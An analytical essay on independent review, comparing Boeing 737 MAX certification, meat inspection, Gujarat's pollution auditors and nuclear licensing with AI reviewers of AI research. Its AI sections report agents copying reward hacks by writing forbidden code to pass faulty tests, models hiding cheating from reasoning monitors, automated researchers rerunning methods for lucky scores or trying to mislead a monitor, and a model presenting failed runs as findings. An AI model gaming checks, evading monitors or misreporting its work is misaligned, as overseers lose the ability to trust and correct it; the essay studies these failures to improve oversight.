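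Boeing disputes part of this account. Its lawyer told the committee that the 2013 discussion had ended with a decision to keep using the name MCAS.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed, up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

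The FAA first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, then delegated the review to Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same thing had happened to that aircraft on its previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had worked out which switches would stop it. The captain of that flight reported several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew didn't know about the remedy.

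The FAA then estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software. It let airlines keep flying the aircraft in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

### Why the warnings stayed inside Boeing

The representatives had the skill to find the faults. Years before the crashes, they asked about the single sensor and the repeated activations. More time or training would not have helped much, because the main failure came afterwards, when Boeing settled the questions internally.

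Individual lapses are unlikely to explain why all four representatives who knew about the simulator test failed to tell the FAA. If each had independently had a 50% chance of reporting the result, the chance that none would was about 6%. But they worked for the same company under the same rules, and no rule specifically required them to pass the result on. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react to the kind of fault tested within four seconds. The test contradicted that assumption, which the whole safety case relied on, yet Boeing could withhold the result without breaking a rule.

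Pressure from the company probably also contributed. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider such pressure a significant problem. The survey doesn't show how many representatives changed a decision because of pressure, and those who had felt it may have been more likely to respond.

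Delegation also weakened the FAA's power to choose what to examine. The agency was supposed to review novel and dangerous features itself, but it relied on Boeing to identify them. Boeing had a reason not to describe a feature as new, because a "new function" meant more work and more pilot training. Sorting code by risk has a similar problem, since people never read a dangerous change that software has labelled safe.

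The FAA's own staff also faced pressure. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their specialists and sided with Boeing. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation replied. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing and the FAA both said the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules were inadequate if an aircraft model that complied with them could crash twice in five months.

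### The case for delegation

Aviation's safety record is the best argument for delegation. From 2010 to 2018 US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout that period, so delegation is at least compatible with a very high level of safety.

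But the record is weak evidence about the newer system, in which companies chose their own representatives. That system took full effect only in 2009, and airlines keep aircraft for decades, so most of those flights used designs that the FAA had approved under the older one. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also prevent crashes. And the figures cover only US airlines, so they exclude both crashes of the MAX, which had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first.

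Delegation may still be better than the realistic alternative. Without it, the FAA would have to hire many of the industry's engineers or approve new aircraft, including safer ones, much more slowly. The committee did not propose abolishing delegation. The practical question is how to use the company's expertise without letting the company control what the regulator learns.

### What changed after the crashes

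Congress tried to answer that question in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new company representative and can fine managers who interfere with these representatives. It must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating decisions on new safety-critical features.

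These changes address the MCAS failure quite directly, but they leave the representatives on Boeing's payroll. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against representatives, but that managers could still do so, especially through salaries and the ranking that determines who is laid off first.

A month earlier, a panel covering an unused emergency exit had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to make a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. They hadn't recorded the removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the panel afterwards.

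An FAA inspector had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which confirms that a newly built aircraft is safe to fly, so delegation was not the immediate cause. The independent signature didn't help because a final inspection can't easily reveal missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) dates Boeing's loss of the power to issue these certificates to the 2024 accident, but the FAA had taken it away for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. ch-aviation (2026) likewise connects the loss to the two crashes.

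After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The cap is a rare example of a regulator limiting a company's output until its quality control improves. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines, far less than the value of even a few weeks' production.

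The FAA has since gradually restored Boeing's authority to issue the certificates. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing's staff and the agency's inspectors taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). It said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely, where they have a better chance of finding a fault like the missing bolts. Alternating weeks also let the agency compare two sets of reviewers on aircraft from the same production lines, although everyone knows whose week it is because the rota is fixed.

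The FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority to certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, after eight months of data that the agency said showed consistent quality. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that the FAA's own inspections and audits continue.

For new designs, the FAA has kept more of the work. When it approved the smallest MAX, the MAX-7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other critical areas. The review took almost a decade, and airlines waited years for the aircraft. Redesigns and the aftermath of the crashes account for some of that time, so it isn't a fair measure of how long independent review takes.

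The FAA then certified the largest model, the 737-10, in October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. According to Boeing (2026), it has an improved system for measuring the angle whose false readings triggered MCAS. Eight years after the first crash, the approval also starts the countdown to deadlines for safety upgrades on US-registered aircraft, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026).

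### Slaughter lines with fewer inspectors

Meat inspection has changed in a similar way, but its effect on time per item is easier to calculate. US law has required government inspectors to examine pig and cattle carcasses since 1906 and poultry since 1957. Inspectors traditionally stood along the slaughter line and checked each carcass for signs of disease by sight and touch. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began testing a system in which the plant's own workers sort out diseased and damaged carcasses before government inspection.

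The department had a good reason to try this. Inspectors can see bruises and tumours but not *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter*, the bacteria that cause much of the illness people get from poultry. Inspectors who left the line could take samples for testing and check whether the plant was clean.

At first the department had its inspectors watch plant workers instead of the carcasses. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the law requires government staff to inspect the carcasses themselves. The department put an inspector back at the end of each line, and in 2002 the court accepted this. In 2014 the department let any chicken or turkey plant adopt a version of the system.

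| Chicken inspection | Birds per minute | Inspectors on the line | Time per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional system, fastest version | 140 | 4, each taking every fourth bird | 1.7 seconds |
| New system | 140 | 1 | 0.43 seconds |
| New system, plants with special permission | 175 | 1 | 0.34 seconds |

A government inspector still sees every bird, but the time per bird has fallen by 75% to 80%. The court's ruling kept the inspector but set no minimum inspection time. A law that required a person to approve every AI-written code change could have the same result.

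The brief look matters less if the plant's workers have already removed the bad carcasses. But their employer loses money whenever they reject a carcass or slow the line. The new system therefore depends on how well the department checks the plants' sorting and how well it measured the results of its trials.

Those measurements were poor. The department reported that chicken plants in the trial had *Salmonella* rates no higher than those at other plants, but the trial plants had volunteered and may already have been better run. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) found that the department had not thoroughly evaluated the trials. For chickens, it had compared two short periods from more than a decade of data, and its pig trial covered only five plants. That same year, the department's inspector general found that three of the ten pig plants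 with the most recorded violations were in the trial. Inspectors at the trial plants did more checks away from the line, which may have turned up more violations, so the counts don't prove that the meat was worse.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that the new system made meat more dangerous. The government ran the trial for well over ten years and still couldn't say much about its effect on safety.

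Faster lines may also harm workers. In January 2025 the department published a study of 11 poultry plants, which found that 81% of the workers examined were at high risk of injuries to muscles, nerves and joints. The risk rose with the number of birds or pieces each worker handled per minute but did not depend on the speed of the slaughter line, so a plant could run a fast line without raising the risk if it hired enough people.

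The department extended the system to pigs in 2019. It cut inspectors on the fastest lines from seven to three and abolished the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour. A union of meatpacking workers sued, and in March 2021 a federal judge in Minnesota struck down the removal of the speed limit because the department had refused to consider the danger to workers. The ruling still allowed plants to do their own sorting. The department then let a few plants run faster while researchers studied injuries. In March 2025 it extended the permits for faster lines, stopped requiring plants to submit worker safety data, and said it would write rules to make the higher speeds permanent.

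### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a controlled test of whether independence improves a reviewer's work, which neither aviation nor meat inspection offers. The test took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

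The state had anticipated the conflict of interest. It recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could disqualify any who filed false reports. These rules did little good. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some.

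The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the existing system, and the other got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
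- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors' reports were about 29 percentage points more likely than the repeat measurements to show a factory within the limits.

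The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and their reports were more truthful where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The worst polluters cleaned up most, probably because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. It saved its harshest penalties,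 such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for them.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Auditors' readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. For example, a factory can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeating them does less good if factories can still hire whoever has a reputation for leniency.

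Rubber-stamping is therefore avoidable, even where it has been normal for years. But the work of Gujarat's auditors was unusually simple to check, because a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings. Reviewers of AI research make judgements that are harder to repeat, and a second reviewer may miss the same flaw as the first.

### Reviewers who work for AI companies

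Most people who review AI research work for the company that produces it. Like Boeing's representatives, they know the product well and rely on their employer for pay and promotion. Many also own company shares, which may rise in value if the next model arrives sooner. Their position is weaker in one respect. Boeing's representatives acted for a government agency that could refuse to approve the aircraft, but no US agency has to approve a frontier model before a company trains it or uses it internally.

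The comparison is limited because engineers usually want to find bugs that would break their own product, whereas a Gujarat factory lost nothing when an auditor overlooked its smoke. But Boeing also had strong reason to avoid crashes, which cost it roughly $20 billion. When its managers approved MCAS, they faced a schedule and a budget, and the crashes were years away. Making AI companies pay for the harm they cause may be necessary, but the MAX suggests that it won't be enough to make managers on a deadline accept awkward findings.

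Outside assessors of AI companies are more independent, but they still depend on the companies for access, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories for business. Even METR, which assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, needed Anthropic's permission. Nothing suggests that METR has softened a finding to keep its access. But Gujarat's experience shows why a system that relies on each assessor's integrity is fragile, especially once several assessors compete for the same work.

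Each of the four changes in Gujarat has a counterpart in AI. A regulator or an industry body could assign assessors to companies, and a levy on all the companies could fund their pay. The levy would be somewhat like the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, but it should not need the companies' agreement every few years. Comprehension audits would supply outside examiners, but who chooses and pays them would matter as much as how they conduct the interviews.

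A company could begin repeat checks internally by having a second reviewer read a random sample of approved code changes without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, then comparing the two verdicts. For the team described earlier, rechecking 20% of its 2,400 weekly changes at 40 minutes each would take 320 hours, more than the 200 hours its ten engineers have for review. Rechecking 2% would take 32 hours. If ten engineers had approved the 2,400 changes between them, each would still have about five decisions rechecked every week, enough to expose anyone who approves nearly everything unread. The second reviewer should report to someone outside the team whose work is waiting for approval.

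A bonus for accuracy is harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors were paid for matching a measurement, but a reviewer paid for finding faults may raise trivial ones, and one paid for agreeing with a colleague may guess what the colleague will say. Planted faults are a fairer test because the company already knows the right answer.

In the MAX case, unlike in Gujarat, reviewers found the danger but the regulator never heard about it. AI companies could let reviewers take concerns to an outside body without going through a manager. Companies could also be required to disclose any test result that contradicts an assumption in their safety case, even if it breaks no rule. Someone outside the company should decide which changes count as new or dangerous. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, for instance, a company would have the same reason to understate a new model's gains in capability that Boeing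 had to call MCAS part of an older system.

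## Whether AI reviewers can take the place of human ones

An AI reviewer has no salary, promotion or company shares to protect, and a company can run more copies of it as the work grows. If AI reviewers found faults as reliably as people do, they would ease the shortage of reviewers and reduce the conflict of interest. Some conflict would remain because the company still chooses the model and writes its instructions. The strongest evidence that AI can take over a skilled reviewer's work comes from medicine.

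### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray) in Swedish screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one read the rest. A radiologist still looked at every image and decided whether to call the woman back.

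The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

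An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI support cut the number of readings by about 44%.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but this could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show only that AI support was no more than 20% worse, which it narrowly did.

The gain in sensitivity is clearer, but it doesn't mean that screening missed far fewer dangerous cancers. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* put the number of women with interval cancers at about 82 with AI support and 93 without. The sensitivity figures then imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without. AI support therefore found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Women were assigned at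 random, so the two groups were similar, and most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without AI support. Finding them early may save some women's lives and lead others to treatment they didn't need.

Code review has the same measurement problem. A tool that finds more harmless faults will have a higher overall catch rate, even if it misses just as many serious ones.

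The trial is good evidence for dropping most second readings when one expert still looks at everything, but it didn't test dropping the first reader. Mammography also suits this kind of test unusually well, because readers answer the same question in every case and a missed cancer is usually found eventually, whereas a flaw in a model's training data may never be found.

### Bugs that engineers had missed

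Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the company's past mistakes and found that the tool would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused incidents on its chat website, claude.ai, if it had read every change. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the tool would have added protection.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether the tool could replace engineers. If engineers let through 30 such bugs a year, adding the AI reviewer would leave about 20, but replacing the engineers with it could leave more than 30. The AI might miss some of the bugs that engineers now stop, and the test didn't include those. The test also covered only bugs that broke a public website, where somebody was bound to notice.

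### Why independence matters as much as accuracy

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Let *p* be the chance that each reviewer misses a given fault, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0, one reviewer's miss reveals nothing about the other's. At ρ = 1, they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

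*both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)*

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a fault when their errors are independent. The second term adds the effect of correlated errors, which is the correlation multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults and their errors are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as high.

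| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Chance that the second catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Greater accuracy doesn't always make up for a loss of independence. When the reviewers have different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes

*both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]*

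Suppose an engineer misses 20% of faults. Adding an AI reviewer that misses only 10%, but whose errors correlate with the engineer's at 0.5, leaves 8% of faults undetected. Adding a second engineer who also misses 20%, but whose errors are independent of the first's, leaves 4%.

Anthropic's figure of one-third belongs in the last column of the table because it measures how often the AI caught bugs that people had missed. If people and the AI each missed 20% of all bugs, the figure would imply a correlation of about 0.58 between their errors. But if the AI misses two-thirds of all bugs of this kind, their errors could be fully independent, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether they are correlated.

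Running more copies of one model helps only with its random errors. If a model can never detect 10% of faults and randomly misses 11% of the rest, it misses about 20% in total. Two copies together would miss about 11%, and five copies or a hundred would miss about 10%.

A company can measure how often human and AI reviewers miss the same faults by planting faults and having each review the same work separately. If each misses 40 of 200 planted faults, both should miss about 8 of the same ones if their errors are independent, and about 24 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

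### Errors that models share

Copies of one model can share blind spots. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that models can even share mistakes with the people who check them. Developers train models partly on human approval, which makes the errors people notice rarer. The errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to catch, and an AI reviewer that learned from the same human judgements may overlook them too.

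Having one company's model review the work of another's probably helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models shared many of their errors even when different companies had made them.

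Models may also be too lenient with their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more. If that bias carries over to code, a company that uses its best model to both write and review code will approve too much, and upgrading the model may not help.

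### Cheating that spreads between agents

Faults can also become correlated because agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

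In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, though that result is consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 3%. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. When more agents cheat, even a very accurate reviewer lets more cheats through. If the reviewer misses 1 cheat in 172, an average of about two get through per 1,000 submissions when 34% are cheats, compared with fewer than one when 7% are.

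The timing of review also matters. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. If a company lets agents build on unreviewed work, a fault may therefore spread before a reviewer rejects it. Early warnings worked better. A message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, though, most agents cheated despite a warning.

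Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always persist.

Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so no company's models are reliably immune. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results concern agents that write code, and it is an open question whether a reviewing model also becomes more lenient after seeing that others have accepted a cheat.

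### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

AI reviewers can also read the reasoning an agent wrote while working, but training can make that reasoning less revealing. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues found that a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Vaid recounts that models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. In October 2026 Google described a similar problem, in which a model took shortcuts that its written reasoning did not mention.

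A company can make its AI reviewer less reliable by repeatedly training agents to satisfy it. Each round of training may teach the agents to avoid the faults the reviewer looks for or to avoid detection, and the reviewer's reports will look better in both cases. Keeping the reviewer's verdicts out of training protects their value as a check, but the company then gives up a cheap and plentiful source of training data.

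### Research with an objective score

Review is easier to automate when judging the work doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems that do research and concluded that their results are most trustworthy when an external checker has the final say, such as a program that accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof. Few research systems have anything close to such a check. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or records that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run.

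Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are an ambitious attempt to build such a check into safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, out of small models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

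For each benchmark, the program measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

*fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 0% would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The program also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. One more benchmark was hidden from the agents to test whether a method had changed the model's behaviour or only its scores on the benchmarks they could see.

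According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect performance. The top method for each of the ten problems also improved the score on the hidden benchmark.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

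Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. Each AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Among 150 equally good methods, the luckiest would typically score about 2.6 standard errors above its true level. The experiment is better evidence that agents can search through many methods when a computer can score them, though people still chose the problems and the benchmarks.

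Even with an objective score, the agents needed supervision. A Claude monitor read each method's code before it ran and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by using benchmark data. Another check compared the code with a short paper the agent had to write about the method before seeing any results. Afterwards, an automated search through all 1,601 attempts flagged 39 as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In others, it had copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor.

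No cheating attempt became one of the reported methods. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the model detected. If it missed half of the attempts, the true rate would be nearly 5%, and the missed attempts would be the kind it was most likely to miss again. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

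In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training. AI can therefore already do part of the work of making its successors safe, at least as measured by an automated audit.

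### Research without an objective score

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, accept that agents can do well on tasks with clear criteria for success. They worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a laboratory test of honesty shows how a model will behave when it has real power. It would be unsafe to check this by giving the model that power and seeing what it does.

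Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, they could all be wrong one time in ten. An AI reviewer could check each paper perfectly on its own terms and still overlook the shared assumption, as could a person, especially one with ten papers to read.

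Their argument is theoretical, and it applies even to agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone. Whole fields of human science have also accepted false assumptions for decades. Researchers usually discover such errors when later experiments fail, but a company that wrongly trusts a dangerous model may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

Epoch AI's *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives a small example of AI misjudging evidence. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code worked and the numbers were real, so to catch the mistake a reviewer had to ask why so many answers were missing. Across the paper's tasks, models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work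 that needed judgement.

An objective score also protects against exaggeration. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". They could measure the shortfall because they had a human result to compare with, which most new research lacks.

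### What companies could hand over today

The evidence supports letting AI reviewers take over some tasks, but often more because mistakes on those tasks would do little harm than because the reviewers are accurate.

| Review task | Who can do it on present evidence |
|---|---|
| Finding ordinary bugs in code that is easy to undo | AI, with people rechecking a random sample |
| Second review of important code | AI in place of the second person |
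| Ranking methods by a fixed score | Software, after people have chosen the benchmarks |
| Searching agents' records for cheating | AI first, then people for what it flags and a sample of what it clears |
| Deciding what an experiment means | People, with AI help |
| Approving a safety case or a large training run | People, with AI help |

No trial as good as the Swedish one has compared AI review alone with human review for ordinary bugs. A company can accept that uncertainty if users will soon report a fault and engineers can quickly reverse the change. The same fault in a program that selects training data belongs further down the table, even if the code looks just as simple.

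Having AI do the second review of important code is the closest match to the mammography trial, because one expert still reads everything. If two engineers used to read each change, the company saves at most half their hours, which isn't enough to keep up with an eightfold rise in code. The remaining engineer should also form a view before seeing the AI's verdict. Otherwise their errors will become more alike, and the company will lose much of the benefit of having two reviewers.

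Fixed scores save people much more time, since nobody had to read 1,601 methods to find the best ones. But the agents will exploit any weakness in the score, so people need to use some of that time to choose benchmarks, keep one hidden from the agents, and test the winning method in ways the agents had not optimized for.

People should keep doing the last two tasks in the table for now. They are not especially good at them, but their errors differ in part from a model's, and they can ask questions that nobody included in the AI reviewer's instructions. When the decision is whether to train or trust a more powerful model, a fault that every copy of the AI reviewer misses could pass into the next generation of models, including the next reviewers.

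## Whether anyone can afford to wait for the reviewer

If people keep the final say on large training runs, AI companies will sometimes have to wait for them. Nuclear power is often cited as a warning about such delays. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial reactor, and for decades the NRC took years to review each new design. It is now under heavy pressure to speed up, although slow review was only one of the industry's problems.

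### Paying the reviewer by the hour

The NRC bills applicants for its reviewers' time at the same hourly rate for all staff, recently about $300 including overheads. An application that needs twice as many hours therefore brings in twice as much money, so review doesn't depend on Congress finding extra funds. But an agency that charges by the hour has little financial reason to finish quickly. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) puts some of the responsibility for long reviews on applicants, because reviewers spend extra hours obtaining information missing from applications.

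NuScale designed a small nuclear reactor that a factory could build in modules and ship to its site. The company wanted a plant in commercial operation by 2024. McGough (2014), testifying to Congress for NuScale, called the uncertain time and process of Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing one of the project's highest remaining risks.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | NuScale and the NRC begin talks before an application |
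| January 2017 | The NRC receives the application |
| August 2020 | NRC staff finish the safety review |
| January 2023 | The NRC completes the regulation that certifies the design |
| November 2023 | NuScale and its first customer cancel their project |
| May 2025 | The NRC approves a more powerful version |

The safety review took 42 months, as the NRC had planned. That is less than a quarter of the nearly 15 years between the first talks and certification. If the staff had worked twice as fast, NuScale would still have waited about 13 years.

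The fees were a small part of the cost. World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval* reports that NuScale spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing the information for its application. According to Modern Power Systems, NRC staff worked 115,000 hours on the first phase of the review. At the hourly rate then, about $270, that comes to $31 million, or 6% of what NuScale spent on preparation. Later phases added more fees. A strict reviewer also makes preparation more expensive, but the $500 million includes engineering that NuScale would have needed under any regulator.

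The second review was faster. The NRC approved the more powerful design less than two and a half years after NuScale applied, two months ahead of schedule. The reviewers already knew the basic design. Humans working alongside AI reviewers may rarely have that advantage if each model differs greatly from the last.

### What held the industry back

Supporters of faster licensing argue that slow reviews do harm beyond the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees. A long and unpredictable review scares off investors, so some reactors never reach the application stage. Changes to safety rules can also force a company to redesign a plant after construction has begun, when it is already paying interest on billions of dollars in loans.

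But the NRC has approved many reactors that nobody built. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued combined construction and operating licences for 14 large reactors, and power companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two cost about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion, and opened seven years late. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, spent about $9 billion before giving up in 2017. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand for electricity made the remaining ten unattractive.

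NuScale had similar trouble after it won approval. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* noted that the company's cost targets had already risen. The expected price of power from its first plant, in Idaho, rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and too few local utilities signed up to buy it. Critics quoted by Utility Dive had warned that small reactors have a history of cost overruns and delays.

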